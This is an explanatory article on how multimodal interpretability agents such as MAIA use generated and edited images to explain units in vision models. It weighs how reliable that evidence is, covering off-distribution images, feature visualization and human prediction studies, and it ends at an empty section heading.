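# Generated and edited images as evidence from multimodal interpretability agents

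## What does an interpretability agent do with generated and edited images?

An interpretability agent is a language model or vision-language model that plans and runs experiments on another model in order to explain it. Multimodal agents, which take in images as well as text, study vision models, the neural networks that classify photographs, find pedestrians in street scenes or match pictures to captions. They do this largely by testing the models on generated or edited images. For example, to test whether part of a network responds to bow ties, an agent can have an image generator make a picture of a man in a bow tie, or have an editing model add a bow tie to a picture of a man without one, and then measure what the network does with the result.

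Anyone can follow evidence from generated and edited images by looking at it, but how much it proves is harder to judge and depends on how the images were made.

### Units and the pictures that explain them

A vision model passes an image through a stack of layers, each containing many units. A unit is one neuron or one channel, and its activation on an image x, written a(x), is a number that measures how strongly it responds to that image. A channel in a convolutional network actually produces a small grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, and researchers reduce the grid to a single value by taking its maximum or average. An explanation of a unit is a sentence or label describing which images make a(x) large.

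There is decent reason to think a short label can describe what some units respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Zeiler and Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet in 2014 and found that early layers detected edges while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. But plenty of units respond to several unrelated things, so any short label for them will be partly wrong.

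The simplest way to explain a unit is to run a large collection of real photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. If these all show men in suits, the unit might respond to lapels, ties, shaved chins or the soft lighting of wedding photography. Because these features occur together in the world, examining the exemplars more closely will not reveal which one the unit responds to.

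Feature visualization makes a picture instead of finding one. The procedure starts from an image of random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise a(x), moves all the pixels a small step in that direction, and repeats:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels and η is the size of the step. After many steps the image activates the unit strongly, often far more strongly than any photograph does. It may also look like nothing on earth. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, note that early methods of this sort, which adjusted pixels directly, often produced unrealistic images that were hard to interpret.

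Agent-made images differ from both because their content comes from a hypothesis that a person or model wrote down beforehand. A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt, and an editing model alters an image according to a written instruction. The results usually look like photographs, but they can separate things that photographs tend to show together. For example, a prompt can specify a tie without a suit.

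### One run of MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, the system that set the pattern for such agents. It was built at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, does the planning. It receives a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of the classifier ResNet-152, along with the documentation for a small Python library, and writes short programs to carry out the task. A Python interpreter runs each program and returns the resulting numbers and images to GPT-4V, which uses them to write the next program.

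The library has two parts. One wraps the network under study so that the agent can measure the unit's activation on any image. The other contains tools for finding, making and describing images. Nothing needs to be retrained. The agent never sees the network's weights and learns about the unit only by running images through the network.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a run in which MAIA started with very ambiguous evidence and traced a unit's behavior to neckwear.

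MAIA first called the tool that retrieves natural exemplars, as it often does. The tool measures the unit's activation on the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and returns the 15 of its 50,000 images (0.03%) that activate the unit most. Each exemplar comes with its activation and a mask, which is a copy of the image darkened everywhere except the regions that drove the response. For this unit, the exemplars showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks.

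MAIA then proposed hypotheses. It is instructed to give several at a time, some general and some very specific, and to consider that a unit may respond to more than one concept. Here it listed facial expressions, chins and neckties, all of which fit the photographs. The masks help somewhat by showing where in the picture the response came from, but a chin sits directly above the knot of a tie and the activation maps of deep layers are coarse. To choose between the hypotheses, MAIA needed pictures in which these features appeared separately.

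MAIA can get these images in two ways. One is to write prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and measure the unit's response to the resulting images. Prompts let MAIA keep a concept fixed while changing the setting, as in the paper's example of a bow tie on a pet and on a child. If the unit responds to both, a human chin cannot be necessary for the response. MAIA can also use prompts to test fine distinctions within a concept, such as between different kinds of ball.

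The other way is to request an edit to an existing image. MAIA does this with InstructPix2Pix, a model that takes an image and an instruction and returns an altered image. In the bow tie run, adding a bow tie to an image of a human face raised the unit's activation. The face, including its chin and expression, was already in the original image, so the tie appears to have caused the increase.

According to the editing tool's documentation, the agent supplies a prompt and an edit instruction, for instance "a dog standing on the grass" and "replace the dog with a cat". The tool generates an image from the prompt, edits that image, and returns the two side by side. So the edits in the 2024 system, including the bow tie added to a face, altered images that the system had generated, not photographs from the dataset.

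Both pictures in a pair come from the same generator, so subtracting one activation from the other removes the effect of the generator's quirks if they add the same amount to both. But the quirks might also change how a unit responds to the feature being tested. For example, a unit could respond to a bow tie on a smooth, synthetic neck and ignore one on a photographed neck with stubble and shadows. Comparing two synthetic pictures cannot show this difference.

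After each experiment, MAIA receives the activations and the masks. It can also pass the images to a new instance of GPT-4V, which has no knowledge of the earlier experiments, and ask what the highlighted regions show or have in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this step to limit confirmation bias, the tendency to read results as support for what one already thinks. The agent then chooses which results to log, and any it leaves out are not available to later experiments.

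MAIA then revises its hypotheses and runs more experiments. The prompt instructs it to update its list of hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments, and the log can include a reminder to keep experimenting while activations remain below a threshold set by the exemplars. These rules suit the task as the prompt defines it, which is to find whatever activates the unit most, but they give a surprisingly low response less weight than a surprisingly high one.

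The agent stops experimenting when it judges its results conclusive. It then writes a longer description and a short label. The prompt gives "wheels on cars" as one example of a good label. A reader who sees only the label and a few images cannot tell how many images the agent requested, which hypotheses it dropped, or why it dropped them.

### Before and after MAIA

Most earlier automated methods did not run experiments. In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues from the same MIT group published MILAN, a captioning model trained on human descriptions of units. It looks at a unit's exemplars once and writes a phrase. MAIA's project page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), criticizes such tools for producing hypotheses in one shot, from a limited set of inputs, without explaining what causes the behavior. The criticism is partly fair, because a caption based only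 on 15 pictures of men in formal dress can't resolve the ambiguities in those pictures.

Experimentation began in 2023 with FIND, a benchmark that MIT CSAIL describes as an interactive dataset of functions resembling the computations inside trained networks. FIND included an agent that could choose inputs, observe outputs and revise its account, but this agent worked only in language and could not handle images. MAIA took its subject matter from MILAN and its method from the FIND agent, and it needed image generators to combine them. An agent that studies a language model doesn't need image generators because it can write its own test inputs. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents such a system, which tests competing hypotheses with targeted text prompts.

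Several later systems also make images. Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version of MAIA built on open-source models, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Zaigrajew and colleagues group it with MAIA as an agent that selects exemplars, generates images and edits them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, the MIT group's successor to MAIA. SAIA keeps the same loop and adds a stage in which the agent checks its conclusion on new images.

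MAIA is still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs it with vision-language models small enough to host locally, has it label visual concepts within a larger interpretability pipeline, and prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. Unlike the original, this version's editing tool accepts base images as input, and the exemplar tool returns real photographs in a form the agent can pass to it. This interface would let an agent add a bow tie to a real ImageNet face, which would remove one of the two synthetic steps in the original experiment, though the edit would still be synthetic.

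LINE, the system of Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses a much simpler procedure. A fairly small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a concept, and a text-to-image model draws five pictures of it from a fixed template that asks for a realistic photo and varies the angle and lighting. The concept's score is the unit's average activation over the five pictures. The language model is shown the scores so far and proposes a concept that might score higher. After ten rounds, it tries one broader concept that might cover the highest-scoring ones. In one case this procedure changed a unit's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting". LINE doesn't use editing to find the label, but the team afterwards uses an image-to-image model to remove the labelled concept from pictures and see whether the activation drops. LINE is barely an agent, since the loop is fixed and the language model chooses only the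 next concept. Its explanations still depend on generated images, arguably more than MAIA's do, because after the first round of class labels every score comes from synthetic pictures.

The generators have changed too. Zaigrajew and colleagues count Stable Diffusion 1.5 among the older models and use its successor, SDXL. SAIA uses the newer FLUX.1-dev to make the images for its checks. Better pictures should help with some of the problems below, but not all of them.

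### What an agent-made image has to do

In the earlier example, the unit's activation went up when a bow tie was added to a synthetic face. That image supports the agent's conclusion that the unit responds to bow ties only if four things are true.

The picture must show what the agent asked for. If the agent asked for a bow tie and the editing model painted a dark smudge under the chin, painted a necktie, or put the bow on the man's head, the measurement is of something else, but the record still lists it under "bow tie". Rott Shaham and colleagues report that both of MAIA's image tools sometimes failed in this way. A person who checks the pictures can usually catch such a failure, but only if the pictures are available.

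The edit must also change nothing else that matters to the unit. This is harder to check by eye. Suppose that b stands for the neck region, bare (b₀) or with a bow tie (b₁), and r for everything else in the picture, before the edit (r₀) and after it (r₁). The agent measures the difference on the left:

a(b₁, r₁) − a(b₀, r₀) = [a(b₁, r₀) − a(b₀, r₀)] + [a(b₁, r₁) − a(b₁, r₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the bow tie. The second is the effect of anything else the editing model changed, such as adding a collar, turning the background into a ballroom, or making the face slightly older. The experiment measures only their sum. If the differences between r₁ and r₀ don't affect the unit, the second bracket is zero and the sum is the effect of the bow tie. But an editing model trained on ordinary pictures will tend to add things that usually appear with bow ties, which are the same things the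 exemplars failed to separate from the tie. The problem is worse for images generated from separate prompts, because r may then vary in every respect.

Even a perfect edit can mislead if the network doesn't process the edited image as it processes natural images. A claim such as "this unit responds to bow ties" is normally about photographs, because the network learned from photographs and people will use it on them. If the measurement comes from a synthetic face, the generated skin or faint traces left by the editing model might cause internal computation that photographs never cause. The activation would then be measured correctly but be a poor guide to the unit's ordinary behavior. The MAIA paper counts it as an advantage that the agent can test images outside the range of real data, such as a horse with antelope horns. For a task with a classifier of four dog breeds, however, the agent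 was told not to generate images very unlike those the network had seen. Both policies are reasonable. An image of a horned horse can show that horns are enough to activate a unit, but that result may not apply to the horses the network will actually encounter.

Last, the picture must be typical of what activates the unit. The bow tie experiment, if it is otherwise sound, shows that adding a bow tie raises the response, but not what usually raises it. Suppose a unit responds to any dark, high-contrast shape below a face, including scarves, microphones, beards and rucksack straps. Bow ties would pass the test every time, but "bow ties" would still be a bad explanation, because most of the images that activate the unit contain none. The experiment is evidence about how likely a strong response is given a bow tie, but people may infer from the label how likely a bow tie is given a strong response,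 and the two probabilities can be very different.

The size of the response also matters. If an edit raises a face's activation from very low to fairly low, the activation is still far below those of the photographs that prompted the inquiry. MIT CSAIL's account of the bow tie run gives the direction of the change but not its size. The figures in the MAIA paper do print an activation over each picture, which readers can compare with the exemplars' activations.

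*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) raises a related objection to MILAN, MAIA and similar methods. They focus on the samples that activate a unit most, so they overlook the possibility that even those activations are unremarkable and the unit has no well-defined function. An agent told to find the concept behind a unit will nearly always report one, and the images it made along the way will look like support even when the unit has no such function.

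## When is a test image off-distribution for a network, and why does it matter?

An image is off-distribution when it is unlikely under the distribution of images that a claim is about, so the same image can be off-distribution for one claim and typical for another. For example, a Stable Diffusion picture of a corgi on a beach is an unusual input for a classifier trained on photographs, but a typical one for a classifier that learned dog breeds from Stable Diffusion pictures. For the second classifier, a photograph of a real corgi would be unusual.

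The claim that a unit responds to bow ties usually means that its average activation is higher over photographs with a bow tie than over photographs without one. Checking this directly requires sampling from p(image | concept), the distribution of photographs that contain the concept. An agent that uses a text-to-image model instead samples from p(image | prompt), the distribution of images that the model generates for a prompt. In photographs, a bow tie may be blurry, half hidden by a beard, or at the edge of a wedding group, but the prompt "a man in a bow tie" will mostly produce a well-lit man in the middle of the frame.

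Swapping one distribution for the other does no harm if the unit's average activation is the same under both. But the two distributions can differ greatly even when the pictures look right. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) used three recent generators to make 60,000 images of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier that labelled 93.66% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly was then trained further on the generated images. Its accuracy on generated images rose to 98.73%, while its accuracy on photographs fell to 52.02%. Extra training on a fair sample of what the photographs contain should have done little damage. The damage also depended on the network, since a vision transformer, ViT-Base, kept its accuracy on photographs at about 95% after the same training.

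### Rare content and unusual pixels

Some images are off-distribution because of what they show, such as MAIA's horse with antelope horns. A photograph of a real horse wearing fake horns would have the same grain and lens blur as any other photograph, but it would show something that almost no other photograph does.

Other images show something ordinary but have unusual pixel statistics. A generated picture of a plain horse may be one example. MAIA's horned horse has unusual content, and its pixel statistics could also be unusual because it was generated. If it produced a surprising activation, the cause might be the horns or the way the generator renders horsehair.

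Rare content in a test image is easy to spot, and the agent usually asked for it, but unusual pixel statistics are harder to notice. In natural images, the amplitude S(f) of detail at spatial frequency f falls as the detail gets finer, roughly as S(f) ∝ f^(−α). Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, cite earlier findings that diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, often deviate from this pattern by shifting toward high frequencies. They also cite evidence that convolutional networks rely heavily on high-frequency information. So a convolutional unit could respond to the texture of a generated picture even when a person sees nothing wrong with it.

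Adamkiewicz and colleagues studied which aspects of generated images differ most from photographs. They trained classifiers on the output of 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and tested them on photographs. Some classifiers received only depth maps, which keep shapes but discard color and texture. Others could use only 9-by-9-pixel patches, which contain texture but almost no shape. The performance gap between training on generated images and training on photographs was much narrower for depth maps than for patches. The generators had mostly got shapes right but textures wrong, which matters for interpretability because many units, especially in earlier layers, respond to texture.

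Generated images also tend to differ from human-made ones in the feature space of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. A network's *feature space* is the space of numbers it computes from images. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) reports that real images form a compact cluster in the feature space of CLIP's image encoder, and that most generated images lie outside that cluster. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) found that human and AI-generated paintings separated along the main directions in which CLIP's representations vary, although nobody had trained CLIP to tell them apart. It also found changes to images that people could barely perceive but that substantially altered CLIP's representation.

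A particular unit may respond no differently to a generated image, even when the image is off-distribution for the network. For example, a unit that depends only on coarse shape may return nearly the same activation for a photograph and a generated picture of the same scene, even if another part of the network easily distinguishes them. Off-distribution pixels are therefore a reason to check the response of the specific unit being studied.

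A set of generated images can be unrepresentative even when each one would pass as a photograph. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators concentrate on a narrow, polished range of images that leaves out much of the variety in real ones. Classifiers trained on images from newer generators did worse on photographs than those trained on images from older generators, at least when the prompts were bare class names. Detailed prompts helped, but the images still covered too little of the real range. An agent's prompts are often closer to a class name than to a detailed caption, so a newer generator may give it more convincing images but a less representative sample.

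### The case for artificial images

Agents often have a good reason to make off-distribution images. Suppose a unit's activation is

a(x) = αt + βs

where t is 1 if the picture contains a bow tie and 0 otherwise, and s does the same for a suit. If bow ties and suits always appear together in photographs, then t always equals s, and photographs reveal only the sum α + β. A single picture of a bow tie without a suit gives α directly.

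That picture is necessarily off-distribution, because it breaks a pattern that the photographs follow. Rejecting every off-distribution test therefore means rejecting the tests that can separate the effect of the tie from that of the suit. In reality, a few photographs of bow ties without suits exist, but they may be hard to find and unusual in other ways (cats in bow ties, for instance).

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that creating images by optimization separates the things that cause a unit's behavior from things that merely accompany the causes. It shows units in GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) whose natural exemplars suggest that they detect baseballs, animal faces or clouds. The optimized images suggest that these units may really be detecting stripes, snouts or fluffiness.

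Another of their examples uses synthetic and natural images together. The visualization of one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images at once, with an added term that pushed them to differ. Some of the results had no eyes and one had upward curves, which made fur texture the better explanation. Natural exemplars broadly confirmed it, and they included a spoon with the color and texture of dog fur, which no one would have predicted from the dog's-head explanation.

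Neuroscientists have had the same dispute about real neurons. In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* published opposing articles about the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argued for simple artificial stimuli such as bars and gratings. Researchers had used these to build the standard models of how cells in this area respond, then to discover mechanisms the models lacked, including adaptation to contrast and suppression by a stimulus's surroundings. According to Rust and Movshon, none of those discoveries came from natural images. Their explanation is the one in the equation above. The parts of natural images are correlated in complicated ways, so it is hard to tell whether a cell is responding to a feature or to something that usually accompanies it.

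Felsen and Dan (2005) took the other side in *A natural approach to studying vision*. They said the aim is to understand how neural circuits process the stimuli that animals encounter, which requires knowing how neurons respond to natural stimuli. Most existing knowledge came from simple stimuli, and they argued that natural ones were vital for further progress.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rust and Movshon accept natural images for exploring poorly understood areas, and they treat responses to natural scenes as the standard that any model must eventually meet. They oppose building models from natural images. They recommend exploring with whatever stimuli work, then isolating the mechanism with artificial ones, then testing the resulting model on natural ones. MAIA's bow tie run followed the first two steps, exploring with exemplars and isolating the tie with synthetic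 pictures. The third step would have been to predict the unit's activation on photographs that the agent had not yet used.

Rust and Movshon's argument carries over only partly to agents, because it depends on the experimenter's control of the image. A grating contains little beyond the orientation, spacing and contrast that its maker sets, whereas a prompt sets a few things and the generator fills in the rest. Vision Sciences Society's *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, the program of a symposium on this dispute, points to a possible middle way in simulated scenes that look like photographs but whose parameters the experimenter controls. Such scenes would be much closer to gratings in this respect than text-to-image pictures are.

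Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in how tightly to constrain an optimized image. Without constraints, optimization produces noisy patterns that strongly activate a unit but have little to do with what it normally responds to. Constraints make the images more realistic, and a generative model that has learned what real images look like gives the most photographic results. But they warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which came from the generative model. Text-to-image models are toward the realistic end of this range, so they can reintroduce correlations that an experiment was meant to break, such as the one between bow ties and collars.

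### How Inception-V1 processes feature visualizations

If a synthetic image of a cat explains how a network handles cats, the network should process it roughly as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this idea as a sanity check on the feature visualizations of Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer because each is meant to detect one known class.

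They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each. They then ran visualizations and photographs through the network and compared the activations in every layer, using Spearman correlation. This measure ranks all the activations that an image produces in a layer and asks how well the ranking agrees with the ranking for another image. Raw correlations are hard to interpret, since any two images share something, so the researchers rescaled them:

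similarity = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, ρ_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as those photographs resemble each other, while a score of 0 means the visualization resembles them no more than a photograph of an airplane does.

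The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. The rise is only weak evidence in favor of the visualizations, because the optimization procedure had adjusted their pixels to activate a unit in the final layer. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be acceptable, since a useful visualization could have odd colors or edges. The mismatch was more troubling in the middle layers, where researchers have described units that respond to textures and parts of objects.

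A reviewer of the paper asked whether the visualizations failed because they were off-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of photographs. One was ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs from ImageNet's classes on which standard models lose roughly 10–15% accuracy. The other was NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary shift between photograph collections therefore cannot explain the result. The visualizations either differ in some other way or are much further from ImageNet than the NINCO photographs.

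This is strong evidence about one visualization method on one network, but it is less clear what it implies about any single unit. The correlation covers a whole layer, which can contain hundreds of thousands of values, and most of them may not matter to that unit. A visualization could differ from photographs across the layer as a whole and still activate the unit through the same few features. A visualization that passes the check can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training data in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the visualization passes, and a person looking at it will probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

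They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images give a unit its lowest and highest possible activations, and knowing both values, does not determine the unit's activation on other images. If the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 10, guessing 5 for every image is never wrong by more than 5, and without further knowledge of the unit no other rule can guarantee a smaller worst error. In general, even a guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum cannot be guaranteed correct. Guarantees become possible with strong extra assumptions, for example that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes.

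The theorem concerns the worst case, and in experiments people do predict activations from visualizations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues note that similar results apply to the natural images that activate a unit most, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images. An agent therefore can't tell how a unit responds to other images from a list of images that activate it strongly, whatever their source. A convincing explanation also needs to predict activations on ordinary images that nobody chose for being extreme.

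Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to change its feature visualizations while leaving its normal behavior almost untouched. They advise researchers to use feature visualizations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always to combine them with other methods, including real images. It is unclear how far this advice applies to agent-made images. A diffusion model doesn't push pixels in whatever direction raises a unit's activation, so a network will probably process its pictures more like photographs across its layers. Researchers could test this by running the same check on generated pictures instead of visualizations.

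### Classifiers on photographs and diffusion images

Classifiers trained on photographs give more direct evidence about diffusion images. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) tested a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet photographs, which correctly labelled 79.3% of photographs but only 55.9% of Stable Diffusion images of the same classes. A version trained on both kinds of image correctly labelled 80.4% of photographs and 89.0% of generated images.

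Some of the gap of 23.4 percentage points may come from pictures that didn't show what they were meant to, rather than from unfamiliar pixels. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) made ten images for each of 861 classes and ran them through a classifier that gets 88.55% of ImageNet photographs right. On average, the classifier labelled 4.16 of the ten correctly. It got all ten right for 14% of classes and none right for about a quarter. The generator was particularly weak on animals such as the leafhopper, and the count included some black squares that its explicit-content filter had substituted for pictures. Errors on pictures that don't contain the intended object aren't evidence of how the classifier handles generated pixels.

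The jump to 89.0% after mixed training is consistent with both explanations. The network might have adapted to the generator's textures, or it might have learned the generator's consistent mistakes, such as drawing the same wrong insect for "leafhopper".

The gap is smaller but still present with better generators, released in late 2025. Khan and colleagues tested 17 classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs and on their generated images, before training the classifiers on any generated images. Accuracy fell from 93.66% to 84.73% for ResNet-50 and from 98.83% to 96.86% for Swin-Base, a transformer. Across all 17, the drop ranged from about 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points.

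The size of the loss seems to depend on a network's training data. The seven classifiers that used ready-made CIFAR-10 versions of older convolutional designs lost between 7.4 and 9.1 points. Seven of the eight that were first trained on the much larger ImageNet lost between 1.8 and 4.3. The groups also differ in design and size, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, a gap measured on one network may not hold for another.

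These figures may also make the generators look better than they are. Khan and colleagues used only ten classes, all common things, and shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32, which removes most of the fine texture that generators get wrong. Traces of the generator evidently survived the shrinking, because networks they trained to tell real images from generated ones were still right 97–99.9% of the time for generators seen in training and 79–96% of the time for a new one.

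A classifier can label an image correctly while many of its units behave unusually, so accuracy is a crude guide to activations. For example, *Leaving Reality to Imagination* found that CLIP classifies Stable Diffusion images well, and attributed this to the generator's use of CLIP's own encoders. But the other CLIP studies found that generated and real images occupy different parts of CLIP's feature space, a difference that its accuracy alone would not reveal.

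How closely generated images resemble natural ones also depends on the generator and the wording of the prompt. *CoSy* (Kopf et al., 2024) compared generated and natural images of the same concept by the similarity of their CLIP representations. Of the two generators tested, SDXL generally came closer to natural images, and one of its prompts came closest of all. This comparison is a sensible way to choose a generator, but it measures similarity across CLIP's whole representation, and the unit under study may be sensitive to the differences that remain.

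### A classifier that learned from generated images

One of MAIA's most impressive results comes from a setting where the generated images were almost entirely on-distribution. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 classifier on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background. The pairings change in the test set, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds does badly. The full classifier, with 512 units in its last layer, scored 0.731 on the test set.

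The researchers used a standard statistical method to select the 50 most informative of these units. MAIA then investigated whether each one responded to a single breed in any setting or depended on something else, and kept 22. A simple classifier trained on the same kind of unbalanced data, using only those 22 units, scored 0.837.

Having fewer units does not explain the improvement. Random sets of 22 units from the 50 averaged 0.705, and 22 chosen by the statistical method scored 0.757. Only methods with access to balanced data, in which breed and background were no longer correlated, did about as well as MAIA or better, scoring 0.830 and 0.865. MAIA's experiments evidently identified something real about the units.

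Every image in Spawrious comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA made its test images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the classifier's training, MAIA's experiments and the final test all used generated dogs. The prompt also told MAIA that the network had been trained only on full-body dogs on beaches, in deserts, in muddy parks, in jungles and in snow. It warned against very different images, such as close-ups or pictures of humans, and added that a good unit didn't need to respond to them.

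So the experiment supports the claim that an agent can find out what a network's units do if its test images closely match the network's training images. Researchers could arrange the same match for other networks, for instance by having an agent edit real photographs from the training set. But the experiment is weak evidence that MAIA's labels for ImageNet classifiers are equally sound, because those networks learned from photographs and MAIA tested them with images from Stable Diffusion.

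### Comparing like with like

An agent can often avoid the worst errors by comparing generated images only with other generated images. The invented activations below show what can go wrong when it doesn't.

| | With bow tie | Without bow tie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Generated images | 9.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

This unit responds more strongly to generated images in general, perhaps because smooth skin or sharp edges activate it. Adding a bow tie raises the activation by a similar amount within each row, 4.0 or 3.5. An agent would reach about the same conclusion using only photographs or only generated images.

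Suppose the agent compares a generated image with a bow tie to a photograph without one. The difference is 9.0 − 2.0 = 7.0, almost twice the bow tie's effect of 4.0 in photographs. Replacing the photograph with a generated image adds 3.5, and adding a bow tie to the generated image adds another 3.5. If the agent instead compares a photograph with a bow tie to a generated image without one, the difference is 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5, and the agent might conclude that bow ties barely matter.

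The CoSy benchmark, as Zaigrajew and colleagues describe it, makes a mixed comparison of this kind. It scores an explanation by generating images of the proposed concept and comparing the unit's activations on them with its activations on random natural photographs. One of its scores is based on the difference in average activation between the two sets. The unit in the table might activate more on a generated picture of almost anything than on the photographs. Comparing several candidate labels for the same unit is safer, because their ranking stays the same if the generator raises the activations equally for every label. The size of the score still can't be taken as the strength of the concept's effect.

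MAIA makes a similar comparison when it uses natural exemplars' activations as a threshold for its generated images. In the table, a generated image without a bow tie scores 5.5, close to the 6.0 of a photograph with one. An agent that saw only those two numbers could mistake the generator's effect for evidence that the unit responds to whatever the generated image shows.

The photograph row has weaknesses too. Photographs with bow ties also contain more suits and collars, so some of the 4.0 may be due to those. The generated row has different weaknesses, such as odd textures and an overly tidy sample. When the two rows show similar results, as here, either set of weaknesses is less likely to explain them. If the generated images had given 5.5 with a bow tie and 5.0 without, the unit might respond to suits, or it might respond to photographed bow ties but not generated ones. A few photographs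 of people wearing bow ties with T-shirts would help distinguish these two explanations.

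## Do synthetic images help people predict a unit better than natural ones?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to an image they have never seen. Between 2020 and 2023, a group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, ran three linked studies built on this idea. Participants saw reference images that served as an explanation of a unit, either feature visualizations or natural exemplars, and then predicted the unit's response to query images. They did better with natural exemplars in the first and third studies and equally well with both types in the second, although the researchers had intended the natural exemplars as a simple baseline.

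### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people about units in Inception-V1. They made their feature visualizations with Olah and colleagues' method.

In a typical trial, one side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit very strongly, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. Two photographs from ImageNet, the query images, appear in the middle. One comes from the small group of photographs that activate the unit most, and the other from the group that activate it least. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 next to the query image they think activates the unit strongly, where 3 means they are very confident. There is no time limit, and the screen shows the right answer afterwards. For people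 with no background in machine learning, the researchers described the strongly activating images as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

For one unit in an early layer, the two sets of natural exemplars seemed to differ in whether their stripes ran horizontally or vertically, so a participant could check the direction of any stripes in the query images. In the unit's feature visualizations, the lines seemed to run in random directions. Seven of ten people still chose correctly with the visualizations, compared with eight of ten with the natural exemplars. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants got the right answer and don't know how the participants did it.

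This is a forced-choice task. There are only two options, so guessing gives 50% correct, and accuracy can make people's understanding look better than it is. Suppose a person knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest. Their accuracy p is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1.

An accuracy of 80% would mean that the person knew the answer 60% of the time. Real participants also have hunches, which are neither knowledge nor blind guesses, so k is only a rough guide.

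The first study had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. Each person did one block of trials with feature visualizations, one block with natural exemplars, and some trials with no reference images. Accuracy was 82% with the visualizations, 92% with the natural exemplars and close to 50% with no references. By the formula above, people knew the answer about 64% of the time with visualizations and 84% with natural exemplars. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars and were much more likely to say they were very confident.

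People learned a lot about the units from the visualizations, but they learned more from natural exemplars. The exemplars also took very little work to produce, since the researchers only had to run a photograph collection through the network once.

The second study had 23 participants, 13 of them without relevant expertise, and covered 80 units. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, participants were 72% accurate using feature visualizations and 91% accurate using natural exemplars. With a single strongly activating image as the only reference, accuracy was 64% for visualizations and 73% for natural exemplars. Participants were more accurate with natural exemplars in all four arrangements that the researchers tried.

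Experts did no better than other participants (p = 0.44). Whether the researchers had picked units at random or for being easy to interpret also made little difference. Published feature visualizations often show hand-picked units, which might make the method look better than it is. In the first study, nine of the 45 units were hand-picked, and accuracy on them was slightly higher, but not significantly so for either type of reference image. An analysis that pooled both types found a small effect (p = 0.035). With only ten participants and nine hand-picked units, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from hand-picking, but even on those units, participants were more accurate with natural exemplars than with synthetic images.

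Accuracy varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For one of the hardest units, only four of ten people were right with feature visualizations, while nine of ten were right with natural exemplars. For another, the numbers were reversed. In both cases, the researchers thought the less helpful set was too varied for people to see what the images had in common.

The main result held up in a larger sample. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) repeated the comparison online with 260 people. The half who saw feature visualizations were 65% accurate, and the half who saw natural exemplars were 84% accurate.

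### Do natural references have an unfair advantage?

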